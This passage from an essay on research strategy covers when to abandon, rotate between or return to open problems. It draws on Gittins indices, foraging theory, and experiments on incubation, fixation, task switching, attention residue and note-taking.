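In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved a more general version of this choice, in which someone divides time among independent projects, each project changes only while it is being worked on, and later rewards count for less. The best policy is always to work on the project with the highest Gittins index, a number that depends only on the project itself. Roughly, the index is the highest average return per unit of time that the project offers over any stretch of work starting now.

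When the success rate only falls, the best stretch is the shortest one, so the index is the current success rate times the value of the problem. This rule gives the 8.5 weeks. When the success rate rises at first, the index also depends on later success rates. In the immersion example, the success rate on the first day is zero, but a researcher prepared to stay for about 13 weeks can expect an average of 3.8 per cent a week. She should choose this problem over one that offers 3 per cent a week immediately. Gittins's result requires that switching carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, no index of this kind gives the best policy in every case.

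The economist Martin Weitzman studied a related problem in 1979. A searcher pays to open closed boxes with uncertain prizes and keeps only the best prize she finds. Under Weitzman's rule, she often opens the riskier box first. Suppose each box costs $1 to open. One certainly contains $10, and the other has a 20% chance of containing $40 and is otherwise empty. The second box has a lower average prize, $8, but she should open it first because she can still take the $10 if it is empty. This supports Schulman's exception for ideas that are quick to try and have a large upside. It supports longer excursions much less, because the searcher sees what a box contains as soon as she opens it, while a week on an open problem usually doesn't settle whether it is tractable.

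### Berries and theorems

Biologists have asked a similar question about when a bird eating berries from a tree should fly to another, since it finds them more and more slowly the longer it stays. Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary task interleaving*, explain the standard answer, Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976. The bird should leave when the rate at which it finds berries falls to its average rate across all the trees, counting the time spent flying between them. If the trees are further apart, that average is lower, so the bird should stay longer in each one.

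For a researcher, travel is the time it takes to get into a new problem. Suppose she has an endless supply of fresh problems like the second one above, with *p* = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. If getting into each one takes a day, she should give up on it after 2.3 fruitless weeks. If it takes a week, she should give up after 4.9 weeks, and if it takes three weeks, after 8. If it took no time at all, she should leave each problem as soon as her first attempt failed, since the next one would always look slightly better. This is close to the habit Schulman warns about, and it would make sense only if she could get into a new problem instantly. People probably underestimate how long that takes when the new problem is exciting.

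The analogy has a serious limit, because a bird eats many berries from a tree and can tell when they are running out, while an open problem may yield only one result after a year of nothing. Payne and colleagues excluded puzzles with a single goal from their experiments because they needed a measure of performance that grows throughout the task. A researcher has a similar measure when she proves lemmas or finishes experiments along the way. At a real impasse those stop too, and she can only estimate her success rate from how long she has failed.

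### Finding out why an attempt failed

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* also ranks work by its yield per hour, but early on he wants that yield to be information. After more than a year of little progress, he began working this way and then finished a project every four months on average, though he notes that he made other changes too.

For a project whose parts must all succeed, Steinhardt recommends starting with the part that would expose a failure fastest. He used to start with the easiest part, and often had to throw that work away when he met a fundamental obstacle in the hard part. If a part has probability *p* of succeeding and takes time *T*, and a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment, failures arrive at the rate ln(1/*p*)/*T*. In one of his examples, a 12-hour calculation has a 90 per cent chance of working and a two-hour step has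 a 65 per cent chance. The rates are about 0.009 and 0.215 an hour, so the two-hour step should come first.

Steinhardt's formula for ordering the parts of a project doesn't carry over to choosing between problems. It makes sense to look for failures first when every part has to succeed, because one failure ends the project. But if a researcher has several problems and would welcome a solution to any of them, applying the formula would mean starting with the most hopeless one. She should look for successes first.

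Steinhardt's remarks on failed attempts bear on when to leave a problem. If an approach has three steps, and there are ten ways to carry out each, there may be a thousand combinations to try. One failed experiment rules out only one combination, so a researcher who concludes that "I tried X and it didn't work" has inferred far too much. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he noticed that they all failed for the same reason, although he had all the data he needed to see this after a couple of weeks.

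So he asks why each attempt failed, and tries early to show that an approach cannot work. Mathematicians can look for a counterexample to an intermediate step, or run a simulation to check whether the statement they hope to prove is true. People building a system can replace its hardest component with an idealized version, such as one given information it would not have in real use, and see how well the whole system would perform at best. He thinks pessimism about an approach is a good reason to try to rule it out, but is not enough to rule it out by itself. When he tries to rule an approach out and fails, he often becomes more optimistic about it.

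The updating formula shows why that is reasonable. Suppose the researcher in the example has reached week 8.5, with a 0.3 chance that her problem is tractable. She spends a few days on a check that would find a fatal obstacle in half of all intractable problems and in no tractable ones. If it finds nothing, the chance rises to 0.46, and she should stay. If it finds an obstacle, she can leave without wondering whether she gave up too early. Either outcome is more useful than a few more days of the same attempts.

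### When people give up

People respond to some of the considerations in the formula. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave participants unsolvable water-jar problems, in which the solver has to measure out a quantity by pouring between jugs of different sizes. Participants didn't know that the problems were unsolvable, but they had accurate information about how likely a problem was to be solvable. Across three experiments, they tried for longer when that likelihood was higher and when the problem had more possible states to explore.

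Both effects make sense, because a higher starting probability takes longer to wear down and the same period of failure is weaker evidence in a larger problem. But a larger problem also offers less chance of success in the next hour, so the formula doesn't always favour staying longer with it when there is something else to do. Payne and Duggan also stated what share of the problems was solvable, and nobody can give researchers that crucial information about problems like their own.

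Without a good estimate of whether a problem can be solved, people may quit solvable problems about as often as unsolvable ones. In a timed experiment in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, 54 per cent of students gave up on an unsolvable problem and 60 per cent on a solvable one. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, a study of cognitive tests, found that people who gave up on more questions had slightly higher cognitive ability, and that giving up was unrelated to confidence. This suggests that quitting need not reflect low ability or discouragement, but the correlations were weak, and skipping a test question to avoid an error is a much smaller decision than leaving a research problem.

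### Dividing time between two tasks

In most laboratory experiments, participants can't turn to something else when they get stuck, but Payne and colleagues let them. In their main experiment, 72 students had ten minutes to make words from two sets of seven letters, one of which could form many more words than the other. One group could divide the ten minutes as they liked. A second could move back and forth but had five minutes for each set, and a third finished one set before starting the other.

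The students who could choose freely switched nearly seven times. They spent 59 per cent of their time on the richer set. Payne and colleagues estimated that about 75 per cent would have been best, based on 50 other students who had worked on a single set. The three groups didn't differ reliably in the number of words they found. Students with a fixed five minutes for each set also switched, though less often, so giving the better set more time can't have been the only reason for switching.

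How the students divided their time in this experiment made little difference. According to the curves that Payne and colleagues fitted to the results for single sets, an even split would give about 33 words, the students' own split about 34, and the recommended one about 35. Switching was also easy, since it took one click and the letters were on the screen. The experiment shows that people like to switch when it does them little good, but not whether they would switch as freely if each return took a week.

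Their reasons for leaving are more relevant to research. In a further experiment, 40 students had a set of medium difficulty together with either an easier or a harder one. Students who were comparing the two should have left the medium set sooner when the other was easy, but Payne and colleagues found no sign of this. In the last experiment, 24 students searched for words hidden in grids of letters, earned ten pence for each word, and could see how many remained in the current puzzle. Only 54 per cent of the switches they made after seeing both puzzles were to the one with more words left, which is not reliably different from half. With so few participants, a small effect of comparing the tasks may have gone undetected. Still, these students seem to have left because the current task was going badly, with little regard for whether the next would go better. In the example with two research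 problems, however, the date depends on both.

Payne and colleagues reproduced most of the behaviour with a simple model. A person gives a task an initial allowance of 30 seconds and extends it by 18 seconds for every word found. She also has a one-in-ten chance of leaving immediately after finding a word. This chance of leaving fits earlier findings that interruptions do less harm at the end of a subtask and that office workers prefer to break off there, even though success is a reason to stay. A researcher can use this by deciding to leave based on her prospects, then finishing the current lemma or experiment before she goes. If finishing something were her only signal to leave, she would leave her most productive problems most often.

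Wu and Koutstaal (2020), in *Charting the contributions of cognitive flexibility to creativity*, looked at whether people who switch more do better. They recorded 66 undergraduates working on two items for six minutes, free to switch between them at any time. One task was to think of unusual uses for a blanket and a flashlight, and the other was to make words from two sets of nine letters. The students switched about five times in the first task and four in the second.

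For unusual uses, students who switched more often had more ideas (a correlation of 0.34), and so did those who produced more ideas on each visit before leaving (0.40). For the letter sets, the number of words found was strongly correlated with the number produced per visit (0.60) but not with the number of switches (0.04). The letter-set results seem to support persistence on problems with right and wrong answers, but part of the 0.60 correlation comes from how Wu and Koutstaal measured the length of a visit. They counted the responses in it, so a student who finds more words in the same number of visits automatically has longer visits. The lack of correlation with switching is harder to explain this way, though it doesn't show how the same students would have done if they had switched more or less.

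How often students switched on one task was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how often they switched on the other. This is a small reason to doubt that researchers divide neatly into people who suit rotation and people who don't.

### Feeling close, and feeling stuck

A researcher deciding whether to leave a problem usually relies on her sense of how close she is to solving it. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested that sense on algebra exercises and on insight puzzles, whose solutions tend to come suddenly. One puzzle asks how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others, and the solution is to plant one on top of a mound. Students first ranked five unsolved problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. They then had four minutes for each problem and marked every 15 seconds how close they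 felt to the answer.

The 48 students with usable rankings predicted fairly well which algebra problems they would solve. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their rankings scored 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight puzzles, the latter indistinguishable from guessing. Their feeling of being close to a solution rose gradually before a correct answer in algebra, but hardly rose before a correct answer to an insight puzzle. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, which the paper also describes, a gradual rise was more typical of people who were about to give a wrong answer. Not all later experiments have found this difference between the two kinds of problem.

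Research problems probably contain both kinds of work. If a proof has come down to a series of estimates, a sense of being nearly there is some evidence that the solution is close. Before there is any strategy, feeling no closer after a month is poor evidence that the solution is far away. Metcalfe and Wiebe also found that how often *other* students solved a problem was a better guide than the students' own feelings, scoring 0.77 for insight puzzles. No such record exists for an open problem, but it helps to know who else has tried it, for how long and with what methods.

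The students were also too confident. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles and solved 34 per cent. For algebra, they expected to solve 73 per cent and solved 55 per cent. If someone overrated a new research problem in the same proportion as the students overrated the insight puzzles, a true chance of 0.3 would seem to her to be 0.52. From the first day, she would prefer the new problem to the first problem in the earlier example.

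After people have worked on something for a while, they seem to make the opposite error and underestimate how much more they would produce if they continued. Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, asked 24 students to spend ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at Thanksgiving. The students listed about 22 ideas each. They predicted that another ten minutes would yield 9.8 more on average, but they produced 15.0. Independent raters found the later ideas slightly more original than the earlier ones.

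A similar experiment used word puzzles from the Remote Associates Test. After four minutes, participants predicted that they would solve 6.3 more puzzles in the next four, but they solved 8.7. Others, who worked on arithmetic problems, did not underestimate themselves, predicting 5.4 and solving 5.1. The harder people had found the first four minutes of word puzzles, the more they underestimated themselves. Lucas and Nordgren argue that creative work feels difficult even when it is going well, and that people take the difficulty as a sign that they are running out of ideas. In another of their studies, this feeling made people less willing to pay for a chance to continue, and they earned less as a result.

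Together, the two sets of findings suggest why Schulman sees so much premature switching. Researchers may overrate a new problem because nobody has struggled with it yet, and underrate their current one because they are struggling with it. This explanation is plausible, but it combines experiments that used different tasks, addressed different questions and lasted only minutes. Kellogg Insight (2016), a magazine of the business school where Lucas and Nordgren did the work, says it isn't clear whether their results apply over hours, days or weeks.

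Their participants were not at an impasse either. Someone with 50 word puzzles can skip the ones she can't do, and someone listing foods always has more to think of. A researcher who has had no usable idea for six weeks may be right to feel that she is running out of ideas. Nordgren's rule for meetings is to judge the ideas so far and carry on if they aren't good enough. A researcher who applied that rule to an open problem would never stop before solving it, because until then her ideas would not be good enough.

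### Grounds for going back

In the model, a problem's chance of being tractable doesn't change while it is set aside. If the chance was 0.27 when the researcher left, it is still 0.27 a year later. (The model leaves out any benefit of the break itself.) She can still have a good reason to return, because the alternatives may have got worse. If she has also spent two months on a second problem without success, the first may again be the better choice, even though she has learned nothing new about it. A single bad week is a much weaker reason to switch, since it lowers a 0.3 chance of being tractable only to 0.28.

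Something new is a better reason to come back to a problem. Suppose that after ten fruitless weeks she reads a paper with a method she has never tried, and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of working even if all her old methods would fail. Her ten weeks of failure are evidence against the old methods but say little about the new one, so the probability that she can solve the problem rises from 0.27 to 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.3, or about 0.49. That is almost what it was on the day she started.

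A tool that only makes her faster can also justify a return. If new software lets her test ideas twice as quickly, her success rate on the shelved problem doubles from 2.7 to 5.4 per cent a week, which is higher than at the beginning. A stronger AI model may do either or both. Other new results, such as a counterexample to the conjecture or a proof that no method of a certain type can settle it, may let her take the problem off her list for good.

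A collaborator helps most when she knows different methods. Someone with the same training adds working hours but will probably try the same approaches and meet the same obstacle. Someone from another field may recognise the obstacle as a standard problem with a known solution. Outsiders may also be better judges of which shelved problem to reopen, since the students in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment judged their own chances poorly. This is speculative, because the experiment showed only that how often other people had solved a problem predicted a student's success, and nobody was asked to judge another person's chances.

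To act on any of this, she has to remember the old problem when the new method appears. In *Memory for impasses during problem solving*, Patalano and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of word problems, with the same time for each, then asked them to recall as many as they could. In the first experiment, where people solved most of the problems, they remembered the unsolved ones better. But a researcher has usually failed to solve most of the problems she has tried, so one more failure has little to make it stand out, and relying on memory would be unwise.

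Schulman writes down his ideas and results every day and condenses them every week or two. While rereading, he often fills in a piece he missed at the time. He also keeps a separate list of ideas and projects he has set aside for later. Steinhardt's habit of asking why an attempt failed suggests recording the reason on such a list. If a researcher writes "Works if the error term stays bounded as the dimension grows, and I can't show that it does", she knows which result would justify reopening the problem and can check a new paper for it in a minute, which she couldn't do if she had written only "Tried for ten weeks, no luck".

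## What happens to a problem while it is set aside

A researcher who leaves a problem for a month forgets part of it. She is better off forgetting some things, such as the failed approach that came to mind first every morning, but she still needs others, such as the reason her third lemma fails in small cases. Whether the break helps depends partly on which she forgets faster and partly on what she does in the meantime.

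Psychologists have studied the benefits of setting a problem aside more than the losses, and nearly always with people who switch away for seconds or minutes. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which researchers leave open problems for weeks and then return to them.

### Forgetting the wrong approach

The usual explanation of why a break might help is the forgetting-fixation theory, which Smith, Gerkens and Angello (2017) explain in terms of memory in *Alternating Incubation Effects in the Generation of Category Exemplars*. When someone recalls an idea, it becomes easier to recall again, so after a while most of her attempts to think of something new bring back something old. During a break, the old ideas lose some of this advantage. To solve the problem, she still has to see it differently when she returns.

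Smith and a colleague found some support for this in 1989. The longer people waited before retrying puzzles they had failed, the more they solved, and the fewer of the misleading words they remembered. The two changes might have had a common cause, but when later experimenters got people to deliberately forget the misleading words, that also helped them solve the puzzles.

If the theory is right, a break helps only someone who is fixated. *Jumping About* (Brosowsky, Gross and colleagues, 2024), a review of attention and creativity, adds that leaving a problem while new ideas are still coming may well do harm.

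Smith and colleagues tested the theory by asking students to list members of two categories for three minutes each. Some students completed the three minutes on one category before starting the other, and others alternated every minute.

| Category | Average number listed without alternating | Average number listed when alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 17.7 | 16.3 |
| Clothing | 26.8 | 25.8 |
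| Cold things | 16.0 | 19.3 |
| Heavy things | 16.5 | 21.5 |
| Fattening foods | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Camping equipment | 20.2 | 24.2 |

Alternating produced longer lists with more unusual answers for the four loose categories, but made no reliable difference for birds and clothing. Smith and colleagues' results fit better with the idea that people return to a loose category with a slightly different notion of where to look than with the idea that old answers fade during each minute away, since fading should have helped with birds too. Someone who started with heavy things in a kitchen may come back and think of heavy things in a harbour, whereas "birds" means much the same as it did a minute ago. In a further experiment, students did mazes in the gaps instead of a second list. Again only the loose categories benefited, so the benefit can't have come from ideas in the other list.

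Wu and Koutstaal found a similar difference between open-ended and closed tasks among students who switched as they liked. Time away may therefore help a researcher most before she knows which methods apply, since there is little to reinterpret in a long calculation.

In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025), 85 people listed unusual uses for objects before and after a break. The number of uses rose more for objects they had already worked on than for new objects, which suggests that the break helped with the unfinished task in particular. Originality also improved, but not reliably more for the old objects than for the new ones. A researcher at an impasse needs one good idea, so more variations on her old ones would not help her much.

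### Alternating on a schedule

Lu, Akinola and Mason (2017) compared three ways of dividing the same amount of time between two tasks. Some people alternated continually, some switched whenever they liked, and some switched once, halfway through. Those who alternated continually did best, both at producing many ideas and at solving problems with a right answer. When Lu and colleagues offered people an incentive to pick the most productive schedule, very few picked continual alternation. Wu (2017) reports in *Task switching can make us more creative in problem solving* that school leaders also discounted its value.

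Lu and colleagues' explanation is fixation. In Columbia Business School's *Stop stressing so much about multitasking*, they say that people who get into a groove often produce "different versions of the same basic idea", and that a forced switch lets them start afresh.

The successful replication by Parsons and colleagues was part of SCORE, a large American programme that repeated published studies in the social sciences. FORRT records that the averages in the switching groups followed the same pattern as in the original. This is some evidence for the effect, because many other findings failed to replicate. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* that only about half of the 164 papers in their part of the programme replicated. Among results they could express as correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original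 studies to 0.10 in the replications. The advantage of alternating is therefore probably real for tasks like Lu's, but may be smaller than the original experiments suggested.

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2017) used puzzles from the Remote Associates Test to study when alternating helps. Half of the puzzles were misleading, because a common wrong answer fitted two of the three clues. For "stick", "maker" and "point", people tend to think of "pin", but the answer is "match". Every student had up to 30 seconds for each puzzle, which one group got in a single stretch and the other in three ten-second visits, with other puzzles in between.

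In the first experiment, with 48 students, those who made short visits solved an average of 4.2 of the ten misleading puzzles, compared with 3.1 for those who worked straight through. The groups did about equally well on the ordinary puzzles. A second experiment with 172 students gave nearly the same result. The advantage of short visits on misleading puzzles also grew as the seconds passed, which is consistent with people becoming increasingly fixated on the wrong answer when they stay with a puzzle.

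The second experiment tested a longer break. Students returned to the puzzles they had failed to solve, either immediately or after five or ten minutes of visual tasks. Those who had worked straight through solved 19 per cent of these puzzles without a break, 27 per cent after five minutes and 20 per cent after ten. For those who had made short visits to the puzzles, the figures were 18, 20 and 27 per cent. If forgetting alone explained the results, ten minutes should have been better than five for both groups.

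Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan therefore prefer another explanation, in which the clues keep activating related words in memory during the break. But they found no sign that students had become quicker to recognise the answers as words. The differences between five and ten minutes were small enough to be due to chance, so it is too early to rule out forgetting. A break made no reliable difference to performance on new puzzles, which suggests that the students were not just better rested.

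### When alternating failed

The same schedule later gave the opposite result. In *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving*, Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh (2024) had 100 people work on puzzles online, half of them in one stretch of up to 30 seconds and half by switching between puzzles every ten seconds. People solved 40 per cent in single stretches and 35 per cent when they switched. Switching lowered the odds of solving a puzzle by about 23 per cent (odds ratio 0.77). A second study, with 150 people, lengthened the interval between switches to 15 seconds. People solved 34 per cent whether or not they switched.

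Switching seemed to broaden the search. When people in the first study switched every ten seconds, they did not find more answers, but their successive answers were less closely related in meaning. The difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Sio and colleagues suspect that the online setting caused the harm. People at home, with distractions around them, may need longer to get started on a puzzle than students in a laboratory, so switching after ten seconds could cut off a search that was about to succeed. As this explanation predicts, the harm disappeared when people switched after 15 seconds in the second study, though switching still brought no benefit. However, the second study also used different people, in a different country, and some different puzzles.

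The mix of puzzles could also matter, since only misleading puzzles benefited in 2017. The 2024 studies give this little support. Sio and colleagues counted how many wrong words had stronger links to the clues than the answer did, and switching helped no more on puzzles with many such words. This isn't quite the same test, because a puzzle can have many competing words without one tempting wrong answer that fits two clues.

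The evidence for alternating is fairly good for producing ideas but weak for finding one right answer. The results with ten-second visits suggest that a visit has to be long enough to make progress on a line of thought. In research this might be two days for a counterexample search and two months for a new method. A researcher who rotates every week but needs three weeks to find out whether a method works could be in the same position as the online participants who did worse.

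Most of these experiments also used a mild form of switching. As Brosowsky and colleagues point out, someone who goes from listing unusual uses for a brick to listing unusual uses for a bottle changes the object but keeps the task. In their experiment, people alternated between inventing a use for one object and judging how creative somebody else's use for another object was. People were slower and less creative just after a switch than when repeating a task, but this effect was smaller for those who switched often. Frequent switching gave no overall benefit, though people who had scored well on a creativity test beforehand did better with it and people who had scored badly did worse.

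On this evidence, a mathematician working on two conjectures about the same kind of object is in a situation more like the experiments in which switching helped. One who alternates between a proof and a piece of software can expect more of the drawbacks. It is hard to say whether a mathematician would gain from frequent switching as people did in the creativity test, because that test measured only how well they thought of uses for everyday objects.

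### Who picks the moment

Lu's result seems to favour a timetable over people's own judgement, but an earlier experiment favoured judgement. Beeftink, van Eerde and Rutte (2008), in *The effect of interruptions and breaks on insight and impasses*, gave people cryptic crossword clues. One group couldn't switch between tasks, one had to switch at set times, and one could switch when it liked. The group that chose when to switch solved more clues and reached fewer impasses than the group that switched at set times. That group reached fewer impasses than the one that couldn't switch, but solved no more clues. The experimenters used a fairly lenient statistical test, so the evidence for these differences is weaker than it sounds.

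The two findings may be compatible. Continual alternation made Lu's participants switch more often than people tend to choose for themselves, whereas a scheduled switch may have interrupted Beeftink's participants halfway through working out a clue. Perhaps people left to themselves switch too rarely, but at better moments than a timetable would set, since they can tell when a line of thought has ended. This is a guess, because neither experiment was designed to separate how often people switched from who chose the moment.

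*Taking Time to Incubate*, another laboratory study, found that participants who chose to leave their main task late in their work on it did more creative work than those who left early or never left. Because they chose the timing themselves, more creative people may simply tend to switch later. Still, the finding agrees with *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, where people gained more from a break when they had spent longer on the problem beforehand. A researcher who puts a problem down after two days has probably not worked on it long enough to become fixated, so a break would do little to help.

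Deciding when to switch also takes effort. *Interrupting yourself can be more disruptive than being interrupted by someone else* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment by Katidioti and colleagues in which 28 people answered customers' emails while chatting online with a friend. In some rounds people chose when to turn to the chat, and in others the chat window interrupted them at equivalent points in the work. They took about 6 per cent longer over the emails when they chose when to switch. In a follow-up, people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, began to widen a second earlier before a switch they chose than before an interruption.

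A researcher who switches problems once a month will not notice a few seconds of extra effort at each switch. But if she asks herself every afternoon whether to give up on a problem, the question can take up much of the afternoon. She could instead decide only on fixed dates, such as every second Friday, and finish her current argument before switching. This would spare her the daily deliberation, although nobody has tested it on open problems.

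### What to do in the meantime

Rotation fills the break from one problem with work on another, often a hard one. In Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis of laboratory studies, people gained less from a break if they spent it on demanding work. On word puzzles, they gained most from undemanding tasks, even more than from rest. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, a 2026 paper on insight, describes an experiment that compared several break activities. The most helpful one held people's attention but left some mental capacity free.

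It is unclear whether letting one's mind wander during a break helps. Baird and colleagues reported in 2012 that people thought of more creative uses for objects after a break in which their minds had wandered a lot, but Brosowsky and colleagues list five later studies that did not find the effect.

A parts shortage at a manufacturer in the car industry caused much longer interruptions. It stopped production for some employees while others kept working, and Schweisfurth and Greul (2024) compared the two groups in *Unexpected Interruptions, Idle Time, and Creativity*. In the main case, the stoppage gave workers four paid days off, according to *Unexpected Work Interruptions and Creative Performance* (Schweisfurth, 2021). The company had a system for collecting employees' ideas, so the researchers could count each person's weekly submissions. In the three weeks after the stoppage, the interrupted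 employees submitted 58 per cent more ideas than those who had kept working. A second case confirmed the increase, and the quality of the ideas rose too.

Employees submitted fewer ideas, however, when they were interrupted by unexpected work, and planned breaks brought no gain. Schweisfurth and Greul think the most likely reason is *attention residue*, the part of a person's attention that stays on a task after they leave it. They suggest that employees surprised by a stoppage still had their work on their minds and had time to think about it. Those with other urgent work had to force their attention onto that work, and those on holiday had let go of the job before they left.

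This is a rare study of interruptions that last days, and chance decided which employees had one. But the employees were suggesting improvements, which is closer to listing uses for a brick than to finding a missing step in a proof, and they were not stuck. Some may also have used the free days to write up ideas they already had.

For a researcher, turning to a second hard problem looks more like an intrusion than idle time, because the new problem needs her whole attention. If so, rotation may be a poor way to get a fresh idea about the first problem, whatever it does for her total output. The comparison is inexact because an intrusion may interrupt work that is going well, whereas she chooses to leave when she has no worthwhile next step. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan's students also benefited from a break spent partly on mental rotation, which is fairly demanding but has nothing to do with words.

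Even if light work is better for the first problem, she may do well to work on a second, hard problem instead. The second problem in the earlier example has a 0.3 chance of being tractable and takes ten weeks on average to solve if it is, so four weeks of work give her about a 10 per cent chance of solving it. If the two problems are equally valuable, light work is the better choice only if four weeks of it would raise her chance of solving the first by at least 10 percentage points more than four weeks of hard work would. The largest gain in Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan's experiment was about 9 points, and that was the difference between taking a break and taking none.

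Conway's workable problem, with its clear next step and tedious calculations, resembles the kind of filler task that worked best in the laboratory, and it also produces something. A researcher could work on it for the first week after leaving a hard problem, while that problem is still on her mind, and then take up another hard one. This order is based on the factory result, but there is little evidence that the result applies to research.

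The subject of the second problem may also matter. In *Taking Time to Incubate*, people did more creative work on the main task when the task in between came from the same field. The forgetting theory doesn't easily explain this result, since related work should keep the old ideas active. The result fits better with the idea that people pick up something useful from the task in between.

### A mind still on the old problem

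Sophie Leroy, a management researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, coined the term "attention residue" in a 2009 paper. She was interested in how the residue affects the next task. In UW Bothell's *Fresh insights into workplace interruptions*, she explains that a person whose mind is partly elsewhere processes less of the information in front of them.

Leaving a task unfinished doesn't always have this effect. People who expected plenty of time to finish the first task later had less trouble leaving it and did better on the second, according to UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024). Leroy and Glomb (2018), in *Tasks Interrupted*, found residue among people who expected to resume the first task under time pressure.

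A researcher who sets aside an open problem with no deadline should therefore be less distracted by it than an office worker who has to leave a report unfinished when it is due at five. If she has promised a result for a conference in three weeks, she can still set the problem aside, but the one she turns to will probably get less than her full attention.

Leroy treats continued thinking about a task after leaving it as harmful, while Schweisfurth and Greul use it to explain the benefit of a stoppage. Both could be right, because thinking about the first problem while working on the second is bad for the second and may be good for the first. The thoughts do less damage on a walk, when nothing else needs the researcher's attention. It is unclear how far any of this applies to research, because people in Leroy's laboratory left one short task for another. No one has measured whether a mathematician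 is still distracted by an old problem in the second week of a new one.

### Why returning can take days

Once the residue wears off, the researcher has the opposite difficulty of getting back into the problem. In *Some notes on solving hard problems*, Rocca (2022) draws on his hobby of devising new learning rules for machines. He advises taking a long break, from hours to many months, to loosen mistaken assumptions that have come to seem obvious. But in a reply to a reader, he says that for some problems he needs several days or more to get enough of the details in his head to make any progress. He thinks he should stay with those for days at a time, and move in and out more quickly when a problem takes only hours to get into.

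Getting back into a problem takes days, even though a researcher can reread the statement of a theorem in a minute, because her notes leave out much of what she knew. Suppose she is trying to prove that an algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, and left five lemmas in her notes. To use them well, she also has to know which assumptions each one needs, what goes wrong if she weakens them, and which tempting shortcut fails because of an example she once checked. When she set the problem aside, she had all this in mind and could reject most bad ideas in seconds, but now she has to work each one out on paper.

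A researcher who returns to a problem usually regains what she has forgotten by proving things again rather than by reading. The lemmas depend on each other, so she may have to go through most of the argument before she can judge a change to any part of it. If she is building a theory instead of proving a fixed statement, she must also work out again why she chose her definitions, or she may spend a week rediscovering that the obvious alternative doesn't work.

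People also make more mistakes just after they return. In a paper on interruptions, Couffe and Michael (2017) write that people who resume a task can leave out a step, and that such errors have contributed to air accidents and medical tragedies. A likely example in mathematics is treating a lemma as proved after forgetting that one case still needs checking.

A toy model shows how the gain and the loss might combine. Suppose that someone who had completely forgotten her old approach would save ten working days that she would otherwise waste on it, and that someone who had completely forgotten the details would need five working days to recover them. Let the grip of the old approach fade slowly and the details quickly, so that after *t* weeks away her net gain in working days is

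10(1 − e^(−*t*/8)) − 5(1 − e^(−*t*/2)).

All these numbers are invented. The last row of the table shows what happens if good notes halve the time she needs to recover the details.

| Weeks away | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain in days, without notes | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Net gain in days, with notes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |

A researcher who keeps no notes is worse off after setting a problem aside for less than about five weeks, because she has forgotten much of what she needs and little of what was holding her back. If she keeps notes, a break of any length helps.

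The pattern depends on the old approach fading more slowly than the details. This seems likely for a method she has used for years, and less likely for a false assumption she picked up last week. If the false assumption fades before the details, a few days away may be better than a few months. *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult* (Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod, 2012) provides a little evidence on somewhat longer breaks. It found that sleep helped people with difficult word puzzles but not with easy ones, though a night is still much shorter than the weeks in the table.

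### Writing a way back in

Leroy and Glomb's remedy for attention residue is a *ready-to-resume plan*. Before switching tasks, a person takes about a minute to note where she left off, where she will resume and what difficulties remain. The University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018) describes the four studies behind the plan. They include a survey of 202 professionals about interruptions and a laboratory study in which people who had left a task without a plan kept thinking about it and did worse on the next one.

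The last two studies, with 66 and 44 students, tested whether writing a plan helped. The experimenters interrupted the students and had them review job applicants' résumés. Those who had written a plan remembered more about the applicants and made better decisions.

These results concern only the new task. Leroy and Glomb did not test whether the plan helped people when they returned to the old task, though Leroy sees no reason why it wouldn't. That question matters more to a researcher who leaves a problem for months, and the students' interruption lasted only as long as the experiment.

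The plan might even have a drawback for her. If stray thoughts about the old problem sometimes produce an idea, as Schweisfurth and Greul's explanation suggests, a plan that stops those thoughts could also stop the ideas. She might write a plan before starting a second hard problem, which needs her attention, but skip it before a few idle days. She would still need notes for her return, so the drawback is at most a reason to write them at the end of the idle days instead of the beginning.

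A minute is probably too short for a hard problem. The most useful things to record are those that would take longest to work out again. A note such as "Step 4 works only when *n* is even; I was about to try *n* = 3 by hand, and I haven't checked that Lemma 2 allows equality" gives her something to do on the first morning back and reminds her of the gap. Tao does the same on a larger scale by writing up how far he got. Rocca keeps a very short list of the main milestones, along with open questions and special cases for quickly testing a new idea.

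The support for such notes comes mainly from people who find that they work, and the notes may have a side effect. *Improving Memory after Interruption* (Morgan, Patrick and colleagues, 2009) starts from the hypothesis that people rely more on memory when information takes more effort to look up. If that is right, a researcher with excellent notes may remember less of the problem than one who has to keep it in her head. This seems a good exchange for a break of a few months, since she would forget most of the problem anyway. It is less good for a problem she hopes to think about on walks, without her notes.

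A more serious worry is that notes can bring back the wrong approach along with the details. Rocca warns that someone who relies on old work may dismiss an idea because she has already tried it, even though her understanding has changed enough for it to succeed. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, tested the related idea that people can solve a problem they were fixated on when they return to it in surroundings they don't associate with the fixation. Going back to the same desk and rereading the failed attempts may undo some of the break's benefit.

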